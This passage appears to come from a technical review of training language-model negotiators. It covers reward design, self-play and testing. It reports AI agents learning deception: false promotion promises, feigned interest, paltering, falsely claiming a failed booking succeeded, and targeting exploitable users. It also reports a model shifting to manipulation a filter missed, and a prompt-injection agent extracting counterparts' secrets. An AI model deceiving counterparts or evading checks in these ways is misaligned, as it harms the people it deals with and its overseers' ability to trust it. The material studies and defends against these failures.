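The results against the GPT-5.4 seller show the difference between claiming value and enlarging it. The trained buyer earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer but closed only 75% of the possible deals, compared with the GPT-5.4 buyer's 91%. If every product's surplus counts equally, the trained buyer's negotiations created about 18% less value. In the job offer, an agent with the same habits might demand both an early start and work in the office, give up a little on each, and end at the split.

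The same own-payoff reward can teach an agent to make trades when there are more issues. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains a seller on contracts with 7 to 10 issues, against a buyer that does not learn. The seller's reward is its own payoff, with a fixed penalty for no deal and small penalties for malformed messages and for prolonging the talks. The two sides' interests are directly opposed on three to five of the issues. On the others, each side's preferred option is random, and differences in what the sides care about leave room for trades. A selfish seller can therefore do better by giving way on issues that matter little to it.

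The seller can also do better by taking everything from a buyer who gives in. This is plausible because the language models in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations often made concessions without getting much back. A rising reward for the seller may reflect only such concessions, so developers need to record the buyer's payoff as well.

### A partner that walks away

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the training partner matters. The experiment used small recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, that divided books, hats and balls with a partner. Each item had a different value to each side, and a side could earn at most 10 points. The usual training partner was a network that imitated people in recorded negotiations. About 80% of those negotiations had ended in agreement, so the network tended to accept almost anything. In one case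 it accepted a division that gave it nothing and gave the agent in training 8 points. An agent that practises with such a partner never learns that people may walk away from a bad offer.

The researchers tried two remedies. They changed the reward from the agent's own points to a "fair" one,

reward = own points − 0.75 × the difference between the two sides' points

and they changed the partner to an agent that had already learned to be selfish or fair. If a dialogue reached 20 messages, it counted as a walkaway and both sides got nothing. On the job offer, the fair reward would be 42 for the home days, 40 for the logroll and about 26 for the early start with a hybrid week, so it would discourage the lopsided deal. Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with nearly 100 people.

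| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitates people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Own points | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 10% |
| Own points | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Fair | Imitates people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6% |

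The agents' own points did not differ significantly, but their partners' points did. Among the agents that pursued only their own points, the one trained with a selfish partner left people with the most points. Chawla and colleagues explain that this agent earned nothing in training whenever it refused to compromise, so it learned to make concessions even though it was not rewarded for its partner's points.

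They also suggest that it learned to find creative solutions. In one conversation, a person valued only the book, and the agent took the ball and two hats, which gave the person 10 points and the agent 7. But fewer walkaways account for about 70% of the 1.81-point rise in joint points over the agent trained in the usual way. In completed deals alone, joint points rose from 12.82 to 13.39, and each average has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

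Training with a selfish partner made no clear difference to agents with the fair reward, so it is not always the best choice. People were more satisfied with the agents trained on the fair reward and liked them more, which matters if the same person and agent will negotiate again. Chawla and colleagues thought that an agent rewarded only for its own result should practise with a variety of partners, so that it could judge when to press and when to concede. When they tried this, training became unstable, perhaps because the conversations were too short for the agent to tell what kind of partner it had.

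### People as judges

People would be the most realistic partners, but they are too slow and expensive for most of the training. The price experiment needed about 30,700 negotiations, while the human test of all six agents above involved fewer than 600. Developers can use human judgement more cheaply by asking people to compare recorded negotiations.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for buyers. They recruited 180 people through an online survey service and asked each to compare 20 pairs of negotiations from the buyer's point of view. After removing inattentive participants, they fitted a score to the choices:

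score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price cut + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share is the buyer's part of the gap between its limit and the seller's cost. The price cut measures how far the price fell from the seller's opening offer towards that cost. The product match compares descriptions of the product bought and the one originally wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same. The score reached 0.80 at predicting people's choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People cared about getting the right product as well as a low price.

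The researchers then trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to imitate the buyers in the negotiations that people preferred. This is simpler than GRPO because the model copies finished examples instead of trying moves and receiving rewards. They compared it with the same model given either an ordinary prompt or one that included the formula, and scored failed talks as zero.

| Buyer | One product: score, deal rate | Several products: score, deal rate |
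|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.325, 89% | 0.986, 65% |
| Prompt with the formula | 1.413, 91% | 1.410, 87% |
| Trained on preferred negotiations | 1.332, 90% | 1.459, 93% |

Training made a large difference when there were several products but almost none when there was one. Most of the gain came from closing more deals. Dividing the scores by the deal rates gives an average score per closed deal of about 1.51 before training and 1.57 after.

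The main weakness for integrative bargaining is that participants judged on the buyer's behalf, so the score leaves out the seller's interests and counts a low price twice. The product match could reward a useful change of product, but a similar description does not guarantee similar value. A buyer who wanted a mountain bike for a small flat might be happiest with a folding bike, which would score only 0.60. To learn what people consider a good deal for both sides, a developer would have to show them both sides' interests.

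The prompts used for the preferred negotiations also allowed buyers and sellers to be deceptive. Oh and colleagues warn that this may normalise deceptive tactics.

### Copies with opposed values

Self-play, in which a model negotiates with copies of itself, provides an unlimited supply of partners, and the developer can give the copies different aims. Anantaprayoon and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed roles, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. In each negotiation, one copy of Qwen3-14B learned while a frozen copy of its current version took the other role. The two copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan, which the learning copy then summarised.

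GPT-4o-mini decided whether the negotiators had agreed and rated the summary from 0 to 5, with 0 for failure to agree. The rating covered four qualities that the researchers call knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. GRPO used it to adjust the probabilities of the words in the dialogue rather than those in the summary, because the aim was to improve the negotiation.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then compared solutions to 100 new conflicts. With random sampling, it preferred the trained model's solution to the original model's in 63% of the cases where its verdict did not depend on presentation order. It preferred a version trained on the same four qualities without negotiating to the original only 42% of the time. Practicing negotiation therefore seems to have helped, though the researchers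 did not test the roles, the dilemmas and the dialogue separately.

The results do not establish that the solutions served both roles better. In one test, a client tells a therapist about a crime for which someone else is in prison. One role must protect confidentiality and the other must seek justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed encouraging the client to confess voluntarily, and the judge called this a realistic synthesis. But if the client refuses, the plan protects confidentiality and leaves the prisoner in jail. Separate payoffs for the two roles could have shown an evaluator how much the plan depends on the client's consent. Anantaprayoon and colleagues caution that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise.

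### When the partner is learning too

The prompts in that experiment told each copy to consider the other's aims. When each copy pursues only its own payoff, self-play can destroy value. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found this in three repeated games with several families of language models.

In one game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values each coin at 10 points and who values it at 1. Each player sends a message, then states how many coins it wants. If they claim more than ten in total, the game scales their claims down in proportion. Both players' hands and claims become public before the next round.

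If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five. The player with the high value earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the low value claims nothing, the other earns 100, and since the roles vary from round to round, each player averages 50. This is logrolling spread over time, because each player yields when the coins are worth less to it. Models trained with GRPO on their own payoff told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

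Rewarding the joint payoff solves the problem only if the partner has the same reward. Piche and colleagues compared the joint-payoff reward with advantage alignment, a method they adapted to language models.

| Reward | Points with a copy of itself | Points against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
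| Own payoff, with advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each move. Let A be the agent's advantage at a given turn and B its partner's, meaning how much better than average that turn worked out for each of them. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's move at turn t in proportion to A at that turn. Advantage alignment uses

A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × (sum over earlier turns k of γ^(t − k) × A(k))

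where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ, a number up to 1, gives recent turns more weight. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.

Suppose a generous move loses the agent 2 points and gains the partner 3, with β at 0.2 and γ at 1. Ordinary training would discourage the move with a weight of −2. If the agent's earlier turns add up to +5, the extra term is 0.2 × 3 × 5 = 3, so the total is +1 and training encourages the move. If they add up to −5, the extra term is −3, so the total is −5 and training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary training would. The agent learns to help partners only when its earlier turns have gone well.

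The method accounts for the partner's learning by assuming that a partner more often chooses actions that bring it higher reward. Reciprocity makes cooperation more rewarding. To test this, the researchers trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents. An agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to take most of the value, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which, while one trained against the agent that used advantage alignment learned to cooperate.

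The calculation needs both sides' advantages during training, which a developer has in a staged negotiation. In use, the agent sees only its own information. Training also depended on some variety among partners. The agent sometimes played earlier versions of itself. Without them, its average in a game about dividing several kinds of items fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents get. These earlier versions varied much less than the different personalities that had made training unstable for Chawla and colleagues.

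The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. Averaged over all eight runs of the coin game, the agents took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. A related method can be used to exploit opponents deliberately. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models steered a learning opponent towards outcomes that favoured the models in some games and towards mutual benefit in others.

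Reciprocity also requires a history between the parties. The players in these games meet for many rounds and see afterwards whether the other was fair. A candidate and a firm usually negotiate once, and neither may ever learn the other's payoffs. Reciprocity is better suited to a café and a roaster that renegotiate every month, provided each can eventually tell whether the other kept its side of the trade.

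## Keeping training from rewarding manipulation

The rewards compared so far rank the best honest deals in the job offer in the same order, but a lie can change the ranking. Suppose the firm's agent falsely tells the candidate that only people who work in the office get promoted, and the candidate believes it and accepts an early start in the office. The firm gets 50 points, the most it can get from any contract. The candidate thinks the deal is worth 40 points because of the chance of promotion, but it is worth nothing to them, and their other job offer was worth 15.

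| Reward | Early start, two fixed home days (honest) | Early start, office (false promise) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff | 48 | 50 |
| Firm's payoff plus candidate's reported satisfaction | 88 | 90 |
| Firm's payoff plus candidate's true payoff | 88 | 50 |

Adding the candidate's satisfaction to the reward doesn't make the agent more considerate here, because the lie satisfies the candidate as much as the home days do. Only a reward based on the true payoff ranks the honest deal first.

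Suppose an agent in GRPO training makes four attempts, which end in the split, the logroll, the home days and the false promise. If the reward is the firm's payoff, their advantages are −1.60, −0.08, 0.74 and 0.94, so training reinforces the false promise more than any honest deal. This can happen without any plan to deceive if the agent makes the promise once by chance and its partner believes it.

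The same sentence would be useful if it were true, because the office deal would then be worth 40 points to the candidate and its joint payoff of 90 would exceed that of the home days. The agent should therefore learn to mention promotion when the claim is true and not when it is false, which requires training scenarios with both kinds of firm.

### Learning to feign interest

Agents learned to mislead their counterparts well before current language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to negotiate over dividing books, hats and balls, a game that Chawla and colleagues later used. The networks first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people. One network then practised against a fixed copy of the imitation-trained network, and the algorithm reinforced messages that brought it more points. Some agents also planned ahead by drafting 10 messages,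 simulating five continuations for each and sending the one with the highest average score.

In negotiations with people, the imitating agent averaged 4.7 points and the people averaged 5.8. The trained agent with planning averaged 4.6 points and the people 4.2, but the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 77% to 57%.

In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to this agent. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the four books as if this were a concession and kept the hats, which earned it all 10 of its possible points, while the person got 6. The person also said the ball was worth nothing to them, when it was worth 2 points. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not report how common it was. The people in the recorded talks were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them was unlikely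 to produce a deceptive message, but a search for higher rewards could still select one.

This conversation is a hard case for penalising deception. The agent made an opening offer and said nothing false. Each item also went to the side that valued it more, so the joint payoff was the highest possible.

People use a similar trick when both sides want the same thing. If the firm and the candidate both want a large training budget, the firm could pretend to dislike the idea and then "concede" the budget in return for an early start. In a laboratory simulation reported in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997), participants misrepresented a shared interest of this kind in 28% of their negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet about the shared interest when the other person made a favourable offer. The strategy led to good results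 for those who used it. It was more common among self-interested participants and less common when both parties had recognised what they had in common, so an agent that looks for compatible issues early may be harder to fool.

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, a theoretical paper on software agents, describes the same opportunity. Two agents want to move a block to different places, but some of the work would serve both. One agent can pretend that a goal requiring much less work would satisfy it, so that the shared work counts as the other's demand. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that agents in a later negotiation game by Schulz and others also learned to deceive through their moves, without training aimed at deception.

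### Lying before and after training

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of current language models, comes closer to the job offer. Agents negotiated the price of groceries such as rice and soap. In some conditions, one side knew both parties' limits and the other knew only its own. A judge that saw both limits rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying.

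The informed agents of all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 before any training, which means they were often misleading, but this did not help them. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 29% of the surplus as the seller, and the uninformed buyer got 70%. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar for bidding agents, which deceived more when their instructions allowed it but did not win more often.

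Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with each agent's own profit as the reward. The agents got better deals and became less honest. When both sides trained together, sellers became aggressive and won more, and the two sides did not settle on a cooperative compromise. The total value fell below what the untrained agents had achieved. The study confirms that training for profit can make an agent less honest, but it does not establish that lies caused the better deals.

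### Rewarding approval

A counterpart's approval is a convenient reward because it requires no payoff table. To study what such a reward can teach, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt whether to travel.

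In another setting, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave better ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A negotiating agent might likewise learn which candidates believe promises about promotion. If only a few do, its average results would hardly change.

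The experiment shows that a small minority of exploitable users can be enough for training to reward manipulation. It does not show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers built these weaknesses into the simulated users.

A seller's success with customers is another kind of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method had the model imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, and the other also had it predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the pitches for 1,024 new products against the product descriptions.

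| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

Although the models were instructed to remain truthful, one trained model claimed a watch had a silicone case when the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. Qwen made more false claims without selling noticeably more, so better sales cannot explain that increase.

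El and Zou also trained the models to win elections and attention on social media. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained on comments 56.2% of the time. Customers' choices can therefore reward a pitch that also appeals to real people, whether or not the pitch is true.

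### Using the counterpart's true payoff

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for the counterpart's true payoff, calculated by rules fixed before the talks. When the reward is the true joint payoff, the false promise in the group of four has an advantage of −0.99, the same as the split, while the home days have 1.22. The Nash product penalises the lie even more clearly. The firm gains 35 points over its BATNA and the candidate falls 15 below theirs, so the product is −525.

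Rewarding the true joint payoff does not discourage every lie, however. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained seems to have got a lower price by misstating its limit. The lower price left the joint payoff unchanged, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages the bluff. The same is true of the feigned interest in books.

The joint payoff can even reward a lie that prevents an impasse. If the firm and the candidate walk away, their BATNAs are worth 30 points together. A deal for an early start with a hybrid week is worth 65, even if the candidate accepts it only because of a false claim. The agent would learn to lie when it expects the negotiation to fail otherwise.

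If a firm refuses to weight the candidate's points equally with its own, it could keep its own payoff as the reward but count any deal that leaves the candidate below their BATNA as a failure. Like the BATNA test, this would catch the false promise in the opening example but miss a lie that leads to the hybrid week.

### Checking what the agent says

The evaluator of a staged negotiation has both sides' instructions, so a second language model can check each factual claim against them, as the judge in *PieArena* did. The evaluator needs the firm's promotion record as well as the payoff tables to catch the false promise.

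*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checks messages in two stages. The first looks for contradictions within a message, such as a claimed profit of $50 on sales of $20. The second checks claims that require other data to verify, such as a statement about stock or an account balance. A separate category covers pressure without a demonstrable falsehood, such as artificial urgency or unfair terms presented as generous.

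Checkers miss some deceptive statements and wrongly flag others as deceptive. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) had a language model monitor the seller of a used car with a hidden transmission fault. The monitor's precision was 83.3%, so about one in six of the statements it flagged as deceptive was not.

Even a perfect fact-checker would miss deception that uses only true statements. *Artful Paltering* calls this paltering and describes it as surprisingly common. For example, if everyone at the firm worked in the office last year, the agent can truthfully tell a candidate, "Everyone we promoted last year worked in the office." The candidate may wrongly conclude that working remotely would hurt their chances of promotion, and accept the same contract they would have accepted if the agent had lied.

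Removing bad conversations from the training data has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues used another model to delete conversations it flagged as harmful, which often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data.

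### How large a penalty has to be

When a checker does find a lie, the developer can subtract points from the reward. Let p be the probability that the checker catches the false promise, and F the penalty. The lie earns 50 − pF on average and the home days earn 48, so honesty pays better only if

F > 2 / p

If the checker catches every lie, any penalty above 2 points is enough. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20.

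The 2 in the formula is the gap between the lie and the best honest deal the agent can find, so an agent that cannot find the home days has more to gain by lying.

| Best honest deal the agent can find | What the lie adds | Penalty needed if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed home days | 2 | More than 20 |
| Logroll | 10 | More than 100 |
| Split | 25 | More than 250 |

Training an agent to make trades and find new options therefore also makes the agent easier to keep honest. In a negotiation over price alone, the agent may have no honest way to gain as much as it could by bluffing.

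The formula assumes that the algorithm uses the penalty at its full size. GRPO does not, because a large penalty also increases the spread of rewards by which it divides each result. In a group of four attempts, no advantage can fall below −1.73, however severe the penalty. An undetected false promise had an advantage of 0.94 in the earlier group. If the checker catches one lie in ten, the average cannot fall below

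0.9 × 0.94 − 0.1 × 1.73 = 0.67

so training would continue to reinforce the lie. A group of eight lowers the limit only to −2.65. In this example, the developer would have to catch the lie more than 35% of the time, or leave out the division by the standard deviation so that the size of the penalty counts.

Large penalties can also suppress honest persuasion. The candidate accepted the home days only after the agent truthfully explained that managers respect them. Without this explanation, the firm would have got 40 points from the logroll instead of 48. If the checker wrongly flags the explanation 5% of the time, a penalty of 100 points reduces the agent's score by 5 on average, which is less than the 8 points the explanation gains. A penalty of 200 reduces it by 10 on average, so the agent would score higher by leaving the explanation out.

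False alarms also raise the minimum penalty, because they reduce the reward for the honest deal. If p is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the penalty must exceed 2 / (p − f). With a detection rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that is 40 points. Any penalty between 40 and 160 would discourage the lie without stopping the agent from giving the honest explanation. If the checker flags the honest explanation as often as the lie, no penalty works.

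### Penalising false beliefs

Instead of checking sentences, a developer can measure whether the counterpart ends up with false beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after the talks − distance before) / number of the agent's messages

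The distance is the sum of the listener's errors across a list of facts. Suppose the candidate thinks there is a 30% chance that office work decides promotion, and the lie raises this to 90%. The claim is false, so the correct probability is 0 and the error grows by 0.6. A true but misleading remark about last year's promotions could raise the error just as much, and would then be penalized equally. The honest explanation about home days reduces the candidate's error, so it lowers the score. Silence doesn't change the candidate's beliefs, so an agent can still keep its BATNA private without penalty.

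Twenty people rated how deceptive the agents were in 60 dialogues. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with four other measures (0.58 to 0.74), one of which was a count of false statements.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The seller knows five features of the house, and the buyer, another language model, has no reason to suspect deception. In the results below, lower belief misalignment is better, and the first row shows the standard instruction-tuned model.

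| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO trains a model on examples marked good or bad, and PPO trains it on numerical rewards. The PPO agent misled buyers the least, but its task reward of 0.40 was lower than the standard model's. KTO training on task reward alone also ended at 0.40, so something about the training other than the push for honesty may have reduced performance. Training on filtered dialogues by imitation halved the misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

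Abdulhai and colleagues describe the PPO result as a 77.6% reduction in deception. That percentage is hard to interpret, because the raw score can be negative and they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling does not affect the ranking of the methods.

Standard instruction tuning, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, reduced belief misalignment from 0.52 to 0.33 when the large Llama model gave nutrition advice. But it raised misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67 when the model was selling a house visit. Developers therefore cannot assume that a safety-tuned model will stay honest once deception helps it succeed.

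The training experiment covered only the house visit, with a short list of facts and a trusting listener. In a negotiation, the developer would also have to decide which beliefs belong on the list. If the list includes the firm's lowest acceptable terms, the penalty will discourage bluffs about them as well as lies about promotion. If the list leaves out the promotion record, the false promise will not be penalized.

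### Asking again and dealing again

The candidate's opinion of the deal is more informative once they know the facts. After the talks, a developer could show the candidate's agent the promotion record and ask again what the contract is worth. The answer would fall from 40 to 0, so the reward for the false promise would fall from 90 to 50.

*RLHS* (2025) tested a related idea with AI consultants. Evaluators rated the advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, instead of immediately. In three simulated tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. The paper cautions that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

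Rating an agent later can also penalize it for bad luck. An agent may honestly tell a candidate that 60% of people who work in the office get promoted, and the candidate may still be among the 40% who don't. The evaluator should therefore disclose the true probability as well as the candidate's own outcome. Disclosure helps less if the agent has changed what the candidate wants.

Repeated dealings can make honesty the better strategy even without a checker. Suppose the firm's lie gains it 2 points, but if the lie is exposed, the firm loses one later deal worth 48 points and gets its BATNA of 15 instead. Exposure would then lose it 33 points, so lying lowers the firm's expected total if the chance of exposure is above about 6%.

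The agent can learn this only if training includes the later deal. In a single negotiation, a good reputation may bring no benefit. In *PieArena*, negotiators with a better reputation than their counterpart tended to get a smaller share of the surplus, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in reputation. Training on longer interactions can also be unstable, as Williams and colleagues found when they tried conversations of up to 10 steps. Many real candidates will never negotiate with the firm again, or will discover only after years that the promise was false.

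### Protocols that make honesty safer

A protocol is a set of rules about who may send what, and when. Some protocols remove the reason to lie. In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 90 to one bidder and the highest competing bid is 65. Any bid above 65 wins the item for 65, so bidding more than 90 gains nothing, and bidding less than 65 gives up a gain of 25.

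*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested whether language models bid truthfully under these rules. It defines a violation as a misstatement of value that changes the outcome in the agent's favour. In 30 auctions with each of two small models, the item always went to the right bidder. Llama 4 Scout, playing the bidder with the highest value, bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once.

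The second result is less serious than it sounds. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100, and each would have won at 65 if the others bid truthfully. The bids were therefore probably not self-serving misstatements as the study defines them, and the study reports no rate for such misstatements. The bids do show that a good outcome is not evidence that an agent is truthful.

The proposed auction also makes each bidder commit to its bid before seeing the others. The bidder first sends a code calculated from its bid and a random number, then later reveals the bid and the number. This prevents the bidder from changing its bid, but cannot show that the original bid was truthful. The study also used software to check messages against the protocol's rules. The paper acknowledges that such software cannot catch manipulation in ordinary language that breaks no rule.

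The job offer is harder than an auction because each side has private information and no competing bidder sets the price. A neutral mediator could collect both payoff tables and BATNAs in confidence and choose the deal with the highest Nash product. If both sides are honest, the mediator chooses an early start with two fixed home days. If the candidate falsely reports a BATNA of 35 instead of 15, the mediator chooses a start one week later, which raises the candidate's payoff by 1.25 points and lowers the firm's by 5. The mediator keeps the candidate's information from the firm, but the candidate can still gain by lying to the mediator.

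Honesty is easy to secure in some special cases. In the rice negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, sellers' minimum prices ranged from $1.20 to $2.10, and buyers' maximum prices ranged from $2.10 to $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 would suit every pair and give neither side a reason to lie about its limit. When the two ranges overlap, no fixed price suits every pair that could gain from trading. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no voluntary protocol without outside money can make honesty the best strategy and also ensure that every beneficial trade happens.

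A contract can make particular claims safer, though. If the firm's agent says that office work leads to promotion within a year, the candidate can ask for a clause that compensates them if the promotion does not come. An honest firm with good evidence can agree, since it expects to pay little. If the firm knows the promise is false, compensation worth more than 2 points makes lying less profitable than granting the home days. This works only for claims that someone can verify later. To protect the candidate as well, the payment must be large enough to bring them back above their BATNA.

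### Counterparts with unknown payoffs

Many of these remedies need information that a developer has only in staged negotiations. A real candidate has no payoff table, so nobody else knows exactly what a day at home is worth to them. If the firm keeps training its agent on real negotiations, the easiest signals to collect are the firm's payoff and the candidate's satisfaction, the two rewards that favoured the false promise. It is safer to train on staged negotiations and leave the agent unchanged while it deals with real people.

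If a developer does want to learn from real negotiations, someone other than the agent could ask candidates about their priorities before the talks. The answers would give only rough estimates, since even an agent's own principal may give it an incomplete picture. A candidate might also hold a mistaken belief that an honest agent would correct, such as that managers ignore home days. If the candidate values home days more after the talks, the developer would have to check how managers actually treat them before deciding whether to reward the agent.

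## Testing the trained agent and letting it act for people

Training in staged negotiations can give an agent habits that do harm in real ones, so a developer should test for them before the agent negotiates with a real counterpart. The seven checks below compare the trained agent with the same model before training, under identical instructions. The pass marks are suggestions. In the job offer, the agent works for the firm.

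| Check | The agent passes if | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases with new issues | It creates more value than the untrained model, with failed talks counted as zero | It repeats options from training that help nobody |
| Counterparts unlike the training partner | The improvement holds against each type separately | Deals collapse against one type, or the agent gives away its BATNA |
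| Weaker counterparts | They do at least as well as against the untrained model | Joint surplus rises while their payoff falls |
| People | They do at least as well as against the untrained model, and no more of them walk away | Results with software do not carry over |
| A case with no possible deal | It leaves | It signs below its BATNA or talks the counterpart into doing so |
| A case where a lie would pay | It makes the claim only where the claim is true | It makes the claim about equally often when it is false |
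| A survey of the counterpart after disclosure | Ratings fall no further than after talks with an honest scripted agent | Ratings drop once the counterpart knows the facts |

The first three checks need only software, the fourth adds people, and the last three are worth running with both software and people. An agent that fails a check goes back to training. The developer then needs new test cases, because a case used to correct the agent no longer counts as unseen.

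### New issues and unfamiliar counterparts

A trained agent should be tested on a different kind of negotiation from those it practised. If it trained on job offers, it should face a lease or a repair contract as well as job offers with unfamiliar goals. In the preliminary round of the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues let participants practise on the price of a used lamp, then tested their agents on an undisclosed case, the price of a used table. The table was not really a new case, because the same routine works for both. The final round was harder because participants could practise on a rental contract but not on the job contract.

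Results from a single new scenario can also be misleading. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked ten models on six games, one of them a negotiation over a four-issue contract. Rankings from single games scored 0.66 to 0.88 for agreement with the benchmark's overall ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Pooling the six games raised the agreement to 0.95. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough for the same agent to win at least 95% of simulated competitions.

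Counterparts need variety too, and several models from one developer may not provide it. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 and Llama models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models cooperated. Copies of one model are even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that set out to build a computer game together, 18 of which gave their branch of the code the same name.

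The developer should report results for each type of counterpart separately, because an average can hide a failure with one type. If the agent creates 50 points of surplus with each of four types and never reaches a deal with the fifth, its average is still 40, twice what the split yields. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on price had a milder form of this problem with the unyielding seller.

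At least one test counterpart should attack the agent. In the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to trick others into revealing their private negotiating positions, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Another counterpart should lie about the facts. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with this by having an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

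### Weaker counterparts

An agent can pass both of those checks and still benefit its principal at the expense of anyone with a weaker agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers varied the number of agents, how far their interests conflicted and how capable they were. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and by the amount of reasoning each agent could do.

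More capable agents raised joint efficiency and also took more from weaker agents. Both can happen in the job offer. If the firm's untrained agent and the candidate's weak agent split both issues, each side gets 25 points. After training, the firm's agent gets an early start with a hybrid week, worth 45 points to the firm and 20 to the candidate. The joint surplus rises from 20 to 35, while the candidate's gain over the BATNA falls from 10 to 5.

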